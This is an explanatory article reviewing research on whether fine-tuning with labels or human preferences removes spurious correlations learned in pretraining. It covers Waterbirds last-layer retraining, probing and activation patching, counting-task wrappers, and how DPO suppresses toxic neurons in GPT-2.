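# Can fine-tuning with human feedback overwrite spurious correlations in a pretrained model, and with how little data?

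## What the question asks and where it came from

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature of the input and the right answer that holds in the training data but not in general. Large language models pick up many of them. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) describes a model that answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to the meaningless "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". The two strings have the same sequence of parts of speech, and the model probably gives the same answer because that sequence goes with questions about countries in the training data. The model uses the form of the sentence (the spurious feature) where people would want it to use the meaning (the intended feature).

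The word "Paris" might bring up "France" regardless of the sentence around it, so Shaib and colleagues also ran a controlled test. They assembled 21,606 training examples in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern, and trained three sizes of OLMo-2, an open family of language models, on them. The largest, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% of facts correctly in their own area's pattern and 40% in another area's pattern. When key words were swapped for their antonyms but the pattern stayed the same, it still gave the expected answer 93% of the time, which is stronger evidence than the Paris sentence that the model relies on the pattern. Random words mostly broke this habit, with the three models giving the expected answer to between 13% and 24% of such strings.

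Instruction tuning, a round of training on how to follow requests, did not protect these models from spurious data introduced afterwards. The experiment therefore leaves open whether later training can remove a spurious correlation. It also used ordinary labelled examples, with no human preferences, and measured only the models' outputs.

In 2022, the machine learning researchers Robert Kirk and David Krueger asked whether training on human feedback can correct spurious correlations in a pretrained model, and whether people could realistically supply enough feedback to do it.

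### From raw text to human feedback

Pretraining fits a model to a very large body of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. A feature that merely accompanies the right continuation can lower the error just as well as a feature that explains it. Capturing the statistics of text is also a different goal from doing what a user wants. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this an objective mismatch. Developers try to correct it by fine-tuning, which means training the pretrained model further on a much smaller set of data.

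In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write or select good answers to a range of prompts, and the model learns to imitate those answers.

People often find it easier to compare answers than to write them. To collect preference data, developers show an annotator two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a reward model, a separate model that learns from these judgements to score answers. They usually assume that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. They fit the reward model by choosing the r that makes the recorded choices most probable.

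Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the language model to maximize a reward model's score minus a penalty that grows as its outputs drift from those of the starting model, usually the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) version. The penalty is included because the reward model is accurate only on outputs similar to the ones people compared. But the penalty applies to any departure from the starting model's habits, including improvements.

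Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), does without both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Write x for the prompt, w for the preferred answer, l for the other one, π for the model in training and π₀ for a frozen copy of the starting model. The loss for one pair is then:

loss = −log σ( β log(π(w|x) / π₀(w|x)) − β log(π(l|x) / π₀(l|x)) )

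Training minimises the average of this over all pairs, and β controls how close the model stays to its starting point. This raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. At first π and π₀ are identical, so every pair gets the same weight. Later, pairs on which training has moved the model in the wrong direction get more weight than pairs the model already orders correctly.

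Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human judgement with an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, so evidence from RLVR bears on the question only indirectly.

All of these methods give feedback on the model's outputs. An annotator who prefers "France" to "Germany" as the location of Paris would do so whether the model used the question's meaning or its form. The feedback can distinguish between them only in a counterexample, a training example in which the spurious feature and the intended feature point to different answers. An example would be a question about food in Paris worded in the pattern usually used for countries, where the form points to "France" and the meaning to "croissants".

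### The argument of Kirk and Krueger

Kirk and Krueger wrote when GPT-3 was the standard example of a large language model and many researchers expected bigger models and more data to lead to general competence. They objected to the principle behind that programme, empirical risk minimisation, which means making the average error on a fixed dataset as small as possible. They argued that this produces causally confused models, which are wrong about what causes what, because it favours any correlation that lowers the error.

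Their example has three variables. A person tends to wear shorts and to buy ice cream when the sun is out. The model has records of the clothes and the purchases but none of the weather. In sun, a person in shorts buys ice cream 90% of the time, and otherwise 25%. Suppose that 80% of the days in the training data are sunny. The best the model can do is learn the average:

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 25% = 77%

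In a gloomier town, where 20% of days are sunny, the true figure is:

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 25% = 38%

The model is off by 39 percentage points, although nobody's taste for ice cream has changed. (Strictly, the weights should be the shares of sunny and dull days among the days on which the person wears shorts. Those shares move with the climate too, so the point stands.)

More data of the same mix makes the 77% estimate more precise but doesn't improve predictions for the second town. More varied data doesn't solve the problem either, because with equal numbers of days from both towns, the model learns 57.5%, which is wrong in both. Labeling each record with its town would help, since the model could then keep separate estimates. Recording the weather itself would also help.

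Spurious correlations cause worse problems when the model has to act. Suppose its task is to get people to buy ice cream, and wearing shorts predicts purchases well in the data. A model that relies on this correlation might hand out shorts, which would probably not increase sales and might reduce them, since a person in shorts is already cooler. A correct causal model might predict purchases from clothing less accurately but would be a better guide to action. Kirk and Krueger saw the same risk when models trained to predict text are then used to make decisions, because the model's own actions can create situations that the training data never covered. Such situations are out of distribution, meaning that they differ from the training data. In the cases that matter here, a spurious correlation is absent or reversed.

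The ice cream case is harder than the Paris case, where the input contains the meaning of the question and the model only has to use it. The weather is not in the input, so no amount of retraining on clothes and purchases can make the model use it. The argument therefore shows that training on a fixed dataset *can* leave a model confused, but it is less convincing about how often the deciding variable is missing from ordinary text, which is full of incidental clues. A reader raised roughly this objection, suggesting that a deep network could infer the hidden variable. The authors answered that a model could produce hypotheses about hidden variables but could not determine which was right without labels for the environments or data from actual interventions.

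They also considered possible remedies. Collecting data with exactly the right mix seemed intractable to them. Methods that search for relations that stay stable across environments need to know which environment each example came from. Continual training on a model's own experience might come too late if a sudden change caused a catastrophe before the next update. They thought using what a model has learned about causation from text seemed viable but very speculative.

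Fine-tuning on human preferences was already common practice. They reasoned that, for it to work, it would probably have to correct the spurious correlations in the model's representations, the patterns of internal activations by which the model encodes features of its input. They did not know whether fine-tuning could do that, or whether it would take more data than people could reasonably provide. They regarded this as the most important uncertainty in their argument, and they expected the answer to be a matter of degree.

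### The replies

In the comments, one reader pointed out that pretraining text contains a great deal about causation, from the cause of the tides to academic papers on method. The reader argued that a model trained on this text could make reasonable guesses about the effects of its own actions, and that some fine-tuning on real interaction would improve them. One author accepted this as a plausible claim about behaviour, with some doubt about how robust the behaviour would be, but was much more sceptical that the knowledge would shape the model's internal reasoning. Another reader objected that children learn causation by dropping things and testing their parents' limits, which a model that only reads text cannot do.

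Another hypothesis in the replies was that a model learns the real and spurious correlations side by side, then at some point finds a fairly simple causal explanation for the real ones and remains uncertain about the rest. If so, fine-tuning only has to make the model rely more on an explanation it has already learned. One reader cited experimental support for a version of this idea, in which retraining only the last layer of a network can be enough because the right features are already present. The other replies were conjectures.

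Another answer points the opposite way. A reader asked whether a model might fail at the start of fine-tuning, learn from the failure and then no longer be confused. The authors replied that if the further training follows the same principle as before, the model may do well on the new test only because it has learned the new data's spurious correlations. In the ice cream example, retraining in the gloomy town moves the estimate from 77% to 38%, which is right for that town, even though the model has learned nothing about the sun.

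### Three meanings of "overwrite"

As that last exchange shows, the answer depends on what "overwrite" means. In the weakest sense, fine-tuning overwrites a spurious correlation if the output changes, so that the model now answers a question about food in Paris with a dish, even when the question has the sentence pattern of one about countries. In a stricter sense, fine-tuning must reduce the model's reliance on the feature, meaning how much the feature causally affects the output. A model's output can change without meeting this standard, because the model may still compute "France" from the sentence pattern and have learned to suppress that answer on the kinds of prompt that fine-tuning covered. In the strictest sense, the model no longer encodes the feature at all. For many features that would be a strange goal, since a language model needs to represent sentence form to write grammatically.

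Each sense needs a different kind of test. For outputs, researchers use out-of-distribution tests, where the spurious correlation is absent or reversed. Accuracy on data like the training data cannot show whether the outputs still follow the spurious feature, because the spurious and intended features lead to the same answer there. A good out-of-distribution result shows that the outputs are right on the tested inputs, but gives little evidence of how the model arrives at them.

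The main tool for testing reliance is activation patching. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs, a source and a target, and stores the internal activations from the source. They then run the target again, replacing the activation at one chosen layer and position with the stored one. If the output moves towards the answer for the source, the replaced activation influences the output. In the Paris case, after fine-tuning, the experimenter would insert activations that carry the country pattern while the model processes a question about food. If the answer moved back towards "France", that would mean the model still relied on the pattern to some extent.

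*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying model internals, describes the limits of patching. The experimenter's choice of layer, component and position can confound the result. The survey also covers amnesic probing, which removes a feature instead of swapping it. If h is an activation and w the direction along which it encodes the feature, the experimenter replaces h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w, which deletes the part of h lying along w. If the output changes, that is evidence that the model was using the feature, provided the deletion did not damage other information. An unchanged output is much weaker evidence that it wasn't, because the model may hold the same information in several places or reach the same answer by another route.

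To test whether a model encodes a feature, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the feature from the model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the feature, but not that the model uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data where every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still identified the tense of new sentences with about 83% accuracy in one of the models, against 50% for guessing, and did equally well on a model whose training data had mixed tenses. When the researchers replaced the pretrained word vectors with random ones, accuracy for the same type of model dropped to about 61%. Much of the tense information had come from pretraining, and training on a task that didn't need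 it had not removed it. These models were small and of an older design, but fine-tuning is a similar case, since a probe may still detect a spurious feature afterward simply because pretraining put it there.

A model can use information that a probe barely recovers, and it can leave unused information that a probe recovers easily, as Huang and Chang found in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025). They trained a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them together, to count black shapes. In the middle layers, a probe on the patches that contained shapes recovered the total count only weakly. But when they replaced the shape's activation in a one-shape image with the same shape's activation from a two-shape image, the model's count changed from 1 to 2. In the final layers, the probe's accuracy on these patches rose above 90%, but replacing their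 activations had no effect on the count. By then the network had probably already passed the count to the separate token from which it reads its answer. The pattern held over 20 image pairs, but the experiment used one small network and artificial images.

Language models show a similar gap. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues studied a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model judged factual statements under an instruction to deceive. They split the model's activations into about 16,000 features and ranked these twice, by how closely each aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's True or False answer was to each. The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 12 of their top 100, though this is still far more than chance would produce. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the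 answers, compared with 6% for 16 that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for 16 random ones. The probe was therefore a poor but not useless guide to what drives the answers. The size of the gap also varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) measured how readable relations between concepts were in several models and how far those relations controlled the models' word predictions. Two Llama models scored fairly well on both measures, whereas Qwen3 14B often scored reasonably on readability but low on control.

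A failed probe needs to be interpreted as carefully as a successful one. Probes are usually linear, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a failure may only mean that a linear probe cannot recover the information well. Barez and colleagues also point out that the directions representing a feature can rotate during training. A probe fitted to the pretrained model could then fail on the fine-tuned one even though the feature is still there. Testing whether fine-tuning has erased a feature therefore requires at least fitting a new probe to the fine-tuned model.

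### Five views

Researchers have given five broad answers, which differ on what makes a model switch features, how many judgements that takes and whether the change lasts. The most hopeful is that a few balanced examples are enough, because the pretrained model already encodes the intended feature and only has to give it more weight. A more pessimistic view is that fine-tuning leaves the pretrained mechanism in place and adds a superficial correction, which further training or an unfamiliar input can undo. Others hold that fine-tuning can change the model's internal features and not only its outputs. A fourth group distrusts the feedback because preference data brings its own spurious correlations. *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien et al., 2022) found that rewards learned from preferences were highly sensitive to spurious features. Finally, some argue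 that people should give feedback on concepts as well as on outputs, since a person who can name the feature at fault provides more information than a choice between two answers does.

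## The view that a few balanced examples are enough

The most hopeful view is that a pretrained network has already learned the intended feature alongside the spurious one. A spurious feature usually predicts most of the training data but not all of it, so the network can lower its error by also learning the intended feature, which accounts for the exceptions. Fine-tuning would then only need counterexamples to shift weight from the spurious feature to the intended one, and a few hundred might be enough.

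The experiments that made this view popular date from 2022 and 2023. They mostly used images, with ordinary labels rather than human preferences. Tests on larger language models followed in 2025 and 2026.

### Retraining the last layer

In an image classifier, a long stack of layers turns the image into a list of numbers, called features. A final linear layer then computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of those features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argued in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that most of the harm from spurious correlations occurs in that final layer.

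Their main test used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A model could get 95% of these images right from the background alone. The method has four steps:

1. Train the whole network on this unbalanced set in the ordinary way. Kirichenko and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard image network that had already learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.
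2. Freeze every layer except the last, and throw the last one away.
3. Gather a small set in which the correlation is broken. They kept all the held-out images from the rarest combination of bird and background and drew equally many from each of the others, about 500 images in total.
4. Run these images through the frozen network, record the 2,048 features of each, and fit a new final layer to them by logistic regression.

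The new layer had four times as many weights as there were images, so it could easily fit chance patterns in the small set. To limit this, they penalized the total size of the weights, which pushes many to exactly zero, and averaged ten refits on different balanced samples.

Worst-group accuracy, the usual measure, is the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the model handles worst. It rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted to match the training set, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background is a useful clue when the test images have the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the training images. A leading competing method, which requires background labels for every training image, reached 91.4% on the worst group.

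The result suggests that the network had already learned to recognise the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by pasting the test birds onto plain grey backgrounds. A network trained on the 95% correlation scored 73.8% on the worst group of ordinary test images but 93.7% on the grey ones. They also trained a network on data in which the background predicted the label perfectly. It scored 38.4% on the ordinary images and 94% on the grey ones, nearly as good as the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds.

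Many of these features came from pretraining on ImageNet. Without it, the refitted network's accuracy on the worst group was only 53.9%. Training all the layers from scratch on the balanced images alone gave 35.6%. A few hundred images were enough to reweight existing features but far too few to teach the network those features.

The method also worked on text, though less well. Kirichenko and colleagues applied it to BERT, an early language model, trained to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. Words such as "no" and "never" are a spurious feature in this task because they often accompany contradictions. The method raised worst-group accuracy from 65.9% to 74.7%. It also raised worst-group accuracy from 55.6% to 70.1% in detecting toxic comments, where mentions of race, religion or gender are the spurious feature.

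### A two-feature example

A small calculation shows how the output can change while the representation stays fixed. Suppose the frozen network passes just two features to its last layer. The feature b is +1 if the network detects a waterbird and −1 if it detects a landbird, and it is wrong for one bird in ten. The feature g is +1 for a water background and −1 for land, and it is always correct. The two kinds of bird are equally common, and 95% of each stand on the matching background. We also assume that the network's mistakes about birds are unrelated to the background.

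The best weight for each feature is then the logarithm of how often it agrees with the label divided by how often it disagrees:

weight on b = log(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.2

weight on g = log(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.9

The last layer adds these up to get the log-odds that the image shows a waterbird:

log-odds = 2.2 b + 2.9 g

For a waterbird on land that the network detects correctly, b is +1 and g is −1. The log-odds are 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7, which gives "waterbird" a probability of about one third, so the model predicts "landbird". Because the background has more weight than the bird, the model gets every matching image right and every mismatched one wrong, for an average accuracy of 95%.

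In a balanced set, the background matches the label half the time. The weight on the background becomes log(0.5 / 0.5) = 0, while the weight on the bird stays at 2.2. The model is then right 90% of the time on each of the four combinations. Its average accuracy on the original mix drops from 95% to 90%, the same kind of loss as in Waterbirds.

In this example, fine-tuning stops the output from depending on the spurious background feature but leaves b and g the same for every image. A probe would therefore detect the background just as easily as before.

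It also takes few examples. With n balanced examples, the standard error of the new background weight is about 3.3/√n. With 100 examples, the weight typically falls from 2.9 to within about 0.3 of zero. A real network has thousands of features to weigh, many of them irrelevant, which is why Kirichenko and colleagues needed the penalty.

Their trained network behaved somewhat like this example. When they fed it the bird and the background from each image separately, the two scores added up to roughly the score for the complete image.

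### Missing counterexamples and mixed features

In the calculation, the improvement comes entirely from the balance of the new data, and later experiments support this. Earlier work had reported that refitting the last layer helped even when the new data was as unbalanced as the old, which would be hard to explain by balance alone. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the ratio of rare to common combinations from 1:20 to 1:1, separately for the original training and for the refit. Refitting gave significant gains only when its data was better balanced than the original data. Training a whole network at a given ratio led to much the same worst-group accuracy as refitting only the last layer at that ratio. Refitting the last layer therefore takes little computation when counterexamples are available, but it has no special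 ability to remove spurious correlations without them.

Examples that leave out the spurious feature are no substitute for balanced ones. Suppose the new images in the two-feature example all have plain grey backgrounds, so that g is 0. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the error times the feature, so the weight on g stays at 2.9. The model will appear fixed on the new images, but a lake in the background will still affect its predictions. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) generalised this argument in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* and tested it on photographs. They trained a classifier on images in which dogs always appeared with people and cats never did, then fine-tuned it on images with no people. The presence of a person still made the final model more likely to predict "dog", whether they had retrained only the last layer or the entire network.

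Salman and colleagues also found cases where balanced data was not enough. They put a yellow square on some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, trained a network on them, and moved it to a new task in which the square appeared equally often in every class. Retraining all the layers removed the square's influence, but retraining only the last layer left some of it. In another test, the original network had learned to associate men with old faces and women with young ones. The association survived when they retrained the last layer on equal numbers of old and young men and women.

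The two-feature example can explain this if the network passes on the sum b + g instead of b and g separately. Any weight on the sum then applies to the background as well as the bird, and the last layer can cancel the background's contribution only if some other feature represents the background alone. Retraining earlier layers could separate the two. Waterbirds may have been more favourable because Kirichenko and colleagues froze the layers only after training them to classify birds, whereas Salman and colleagues used frozen layers trained on a different, biased task.

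Mixed features do seem to occur. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the same method to photographs of skin lesions. In their training data nearly half of the benign cases had a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones did. To break the correlation, they pasted patches onto some malignant images, and drew the balanced data from a validation set of 240 images. The results were lopsided:

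| Image | Accuracy before refit | Accuracy after refit |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |

The refit caught many more cancers but misjudged far more harmless lesions without a patch, which became the new worst group. Le and colleagues then mapped which parts of the image activated individual neurons in the frozen network, though they acknowledged that such maps may be inaccurate. Some neurons responded only to the lesion and some only to the patch. Others responded to the lesion unless there was a patch, in which case they responded to the patch instead, and the refitted layer still used some of these. The accuracy figures also suggest that the patch still mattered, since the model was more accurate on images with a patch than on those without one in both classes.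 One possible reason is that pasted patches look different from real ones, which would give the model a new spurious feature to learn.

A bias learned during pretraining itself proved harder to correct. Image networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture, so when shape and texture conflict, ResNet-50 classifies by shape only 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted its last layer on 1.2 million ImageNet images with the natural textures removed. This raised the figure to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% for a network trained on those images from the start. Even with a very large set of counterexamples, refitting the last layer can only reweight the features that the frozen layers provide.

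### Retraining every layer

Fine-tuning a language model usually changes more than its last layer, so experiments that train the whole network are a closer comparison. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) studied when a bias survives such training and how far the choice of fine-tuning data can correct it.

They first built a deliberately biased model by training a ResNet-50 to classify the people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, as men or women. For comparison, they trained three others to detect hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all the layers of each network to recognise 11 other attributes, one at a time, with 1,024 images per attribute. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the false positive rate, which is the share of images without an attribute in which the model wrongly detects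 it.

Starting from the gender network produced no more bias than starting from the other networks for seven of the 11 attributes. The four that inherited bias were earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eyebags. Attributes were more likely to inherit bias when they correlated strongly with gender in the fine-tuning data and when they were harder for the model to extract than gender.

With enough fine-tuning data, the starting network stopped mattering. Wang and Russakovsky repeated the fine-tuning with between 16 and about 130,000 images. The gender network's extra bias faded at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for eyebags. These thresholds are rough, since earrings still counted among the four biased attributes at 1,024 images in the first comparison. At that point the two networks were equally biased, but both could still learn the link between gender and eyebags from the fine-tuning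 data.

In a further experiment they changed that link. They set up an eyebags task in which women made up 20% of the people with eyebags, and kept the test set that way throughout. They then raised the women's share in the fine-tuning set, still with 1,024 images. The best-performing network they tried was MoCo, which had learned its features from unlabelled images. Its results were:

| Women among people with eyebags in the fine-tuning set | Difference in false positive rate | AUC |
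|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.46 | 0.88 |
| 30% | −0.27 | 0.88 |
| 40% | −0.05 | 0.85 |

Shifting the share from 20% to 30% cut the bias by about two fifths without lowering AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random face with eyebags above a random face without them. Reweighting the existing images reduced the bias from −0.45 to −0.34. With only 128 images, the shifts had to be larger.

The table shows that the make-up of a small fine-tuning set has a strong effect on the final bias. It doesn't quite show that a small amount of data can overwrite a pretrained bias, because the network was an ordinary pretrained one, not the one trained on gender. Some of its bias, perhaps most, must have come from the fine-tuning set, in which 80% of the people with eyebags were men. The evidence that a pretrained bias fades comes from the experiment with increasing numbers of images, where the harder case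 took thousands of images.

Wang and Russakovsky thought Salman and colleagues were more pessimistic probably because they froze layers. That explanation fits the yellow-square bias, which disappeared once every layer could change, but not the bias involving dogs and people, which remained after full retraining because the new data contained no people. Wang and Russakovsky measured only outputs, so their networks may have stopped encoding gender or merely stopped using it.

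### Tests on language models

Some of the best support for this view in language models comes from *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026). Six instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, judged whether solutions to maths problems were correct. Each solution came with a remark from the user, such as "I think this solution is correct". The remark is a spurious feature because models tend to agree with the user, a tendency they acquired in earlier training.

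On a test set in which the remarks were misleading, the models scored an average AUC of 0.11 without fine-tuning. Guessing would give 0.5, so they were mostly following the user. Models fine-tuned on balanced data, in which the remark was uncorrelated with the answer, scored 0.69 when trained to predict the whole text and 0.79 when trained to predict only the verdict.

Matton and colleagues also tried a remedy that involves no training. They gave the original model several copies of each problem, one with each possible remark, and averaged its answers. This raised the AUC from 0.11 to 0.61. As the hopeful view predicts, the models could already grade the solutions to some extent, but the remark had been masking this ability. In a second task, the models had to tell attorneys from paralegals, with gender as the spurious feature. Averaging over both genders raised the AUC only from 0.76 to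 0.79, while balanced fine-tuning raised it to about 0.94. Most of the gain from fine-tuning probably came from learning the task better and not from dropping gender.

Their theory also has the same form as the two-feature example. If the intended content and the spurious feature are independent once the label is known, and the model's predictions match its training data, then its log-odds are the sum of a content term and a spurious term. The spurious term has a size of 2.9 for a correlation of 95%, like the weight on the background above, and is zero on balanced data.

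However, a language model's spurious correlations can depend on layers before the last. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), researchers planted a correlation between actors' names and the verdicts of film reviews, then traced how a language model used the names to judge the reviews. Early layers added information to the representation of the name, and attention heads in later layers, which move information between words, used it to change the verdict. The model began forming its prediction before the end of the review. Refitting only the output layer would leave these earlier steps unchanged.

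The linear picture may still apply when fine-tuning changes every layer, provided that each changes only a little. A small change in the parameters alters the output by roughly the sum of each parameter's change times the output's sensitivity to that parameter. The sensitivities then act as fixed features and the changes as their weights. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) models fine-tuning this way and assumes that stronger models partly separate intended features from spurious ones. Whether the changes in real fine-tuning are small enough for this approximation to hold has to be tested empirically.

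Counterexamples to some spurious correlations may also help with others. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about images, fine-tuning on a larger share of examples of spurious correlations improved accuracy on other such correlations absent from the fine-tuning data, but somewhat reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

The results are more mixed with the methods that developers use for human feedback. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama models of 3 to 70 billion parameters on data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples carried a spurious pattern. In one case, correct solutions to maths problems always contained certain common words. They compared SFT, DPO and KTO, a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad. The models trained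 on the 10% data often did better, most clearly when the pattern was that the right response to every question about a document was "no answer". In maths, however, accuracy at 90% was similar or slightly higher, which would not be expected if balance were all that mattered. DPO and KTO beat SFT in maths, and SFT did better on most of the questions about documents. The tests scored only correctness, so they would have missed a model that learned the spurious pattern without losing accuracy. The preferences were also artificial, since the researchers constructed the pairs to contain the patterns.

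Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, came closer to correcting a spurious correlation with preference data. They studied reward models that gave too much credit to features such as length, jargon and vagueness. They made counterexamples by having GPT-4o rewrite the losing answers in pairs from an existing preference dataset so that each showed one of these features. They then fine-tuned the reward models on the new pairs and some ordinary ones. To measure the effect, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature.

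After the correction, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often models and people preferred the answer with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. The benefit varied by feature. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon but only 3.4 for length, and it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

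Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. The reward models' preference for lists was initially about as strong as people's, and in every rewritten pair the answer with the added feature was marked as worse. Such data teaches the opposite correlation more than it removes the original one. In the two-feature example, it would push the weight on the background from positive to negative. A properly balanced set would also need pairs in which the answer with the list is better.

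## The view that fine-tuning leaves the pretrained mechanism in place

Fine-tuning can correct a model's answers in two ways that give the same results on the fine-tuning data. In the two-feature example, refitting the last layer on balanced images set the weight on the background to zero, which left log-odds of 2.2 b. The alternative keeps the old weight and adds a term that cancels it:

log-odds = 2.2 b + 2.9 g − 2.9 c g

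Here c is 1 on inputs that resemble the fine-tuning data and 0 on all others. When c is 1, the last two terms cancel and the background has no effect, but when c is 0, the background has the same effect as before fine-tuning.

On the more pessimistic view, fine-tuning usually changes when a language model uses a mechanism from pretraining but leaves the mechanism itself in place. One reason to expect this is that developers usually fine-tune with a much lower learning rate than in pretraining, so each step changes the parameters less. Another is that RLHF and DPO discourage departures from the starting model. A small correction that covers the training cases fits these constraints better than rebuilding a mechanism that many other outputs depend on.

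A probe would detect the background after either kind of correction, so stronger evidence would show that the output still depends on the background for at least some inputs.

### Wrappers on a counting task

A year after Kirk and Krueger posed their question, they and their colleagues ran a controlled test of this view in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain et al., 2023). They trained small transformers to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. In one version, 99.9% of the counting examples in pretraining were about a's and 0.1% were about b's. They then fine-tuned the model only to count b's, mostly in strings with exactly one more b than a. The model could either learn to count b's or count a's, which it already did well, and add one. A program generated the correct counts used as labels, so there was no human feedback.

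Models with little practice counting b's in pretraining relied on the correlation and did well only on strings where it held. When b's made up 10% or 30% of the counting examples in pretraining, the models learned to count b's properly, even if the correlation held in most of the fine-tuning data, as long as there were some exceptions.

Jain and colleagues call the extra step, here "add one", a wrapper. They looked for it in the shortcut models in several ways:

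- **Pruning.** They searched for the neurons whose removal most improved the counting of a's. At the lower of two learning rates, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability, and accuracy at the new task fell.
- **Probing.** A linear probe could still recover the number of a's from the activations.
- **Retraining.** They trained the models to count a's again. This took about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for models that had only ever learned to count b's, which also needed the higher learning rate.

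The pruning result is the most convincing, because deleting a handful of neurons is unlikely to create an ability to count. The retraining result is weaker, since 3,000 steps is not very different from 4,500. The probe also recovered the number of a's in models that had learned to count b's properly. Those models answered correctly when the correlation was absent, so they evidently no longer based their answers on the a's. The probe therefore gave the same result whether or not a model relied on the old feature.

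The outcome also depended on the learning rate. Jain and colleagues built another transformer around a counting program they had written, which made its attention easy to interpret. The model still attended to the a's after fine-tuning at the lower rate. Its attention changed at the higher rate, but only if the fine-tuning data contained no spurious correlation.

They then used fine-tuning to try to remove the ability to write plot twists from language models trained on simple children's stories, and retrained the models to write twists again. One fine-tuning method brought the share of stories with a twist down to 12%, the same as in a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of retraining, the share was 56% in the fine-tuned model and 31% in the control. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests the samples were very small.

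In the counting task, the spurious correlation was in the fine-tuning data, and the ability that survived was useful. The experiment shows that pretrained mechanisms can survive fine-tuning, but it did not test whether fine-tuning can remove a spurious correlation learned in pretraining.

### Toxic neurons after DPO

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern after preference training. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, they studied how DPO stopped GPT-2 medium, a small early language model, from producing toxic text.

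Each of the model's 24 layers contains a block of 4,096 neurons. A neuron has a key vector k, which determines what it responds to, and a value vector v, which determines what it adds. If x is the model's current activation, the block adds this sum to it:

f(x·k₁) v₁ + f(x·k₂) v₂ + …

The function f leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into numbers near zero. A neuron therefore has a large effect only when x points in roughly the direction of its key.

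Lee and colleagues looked for the neurons that promoted toxic words by training a probe to recognise toxic comments and picking out the value vectors closest to the probe's direction. Several of these vectors raised the probability of swear words or insults. Subtracting one of them from the activations near the output lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. These directions therefore affect the output as well as correlating with toxicity.

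They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of continuations, one ordinary and one toxic. They produced the toxic ones by steering the model towards the probe's direction, so nobody judged the pairs. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs, and the toxicity score fell to 0.208.

The toxic neurons hardly changed, and their keys and values, like the rest of the model's parameters, had a cosine similarity of more than 0.99 with the originals. But many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a consistent shift in x, away from the toxic neurons' keys, so these neurons responded less. Much of the shift came from neurons that the prompts did not activate. The function f gives such neurons a slightly negative output rather than zero, so small changes to the value vectors of many of them could move x without changing much else.

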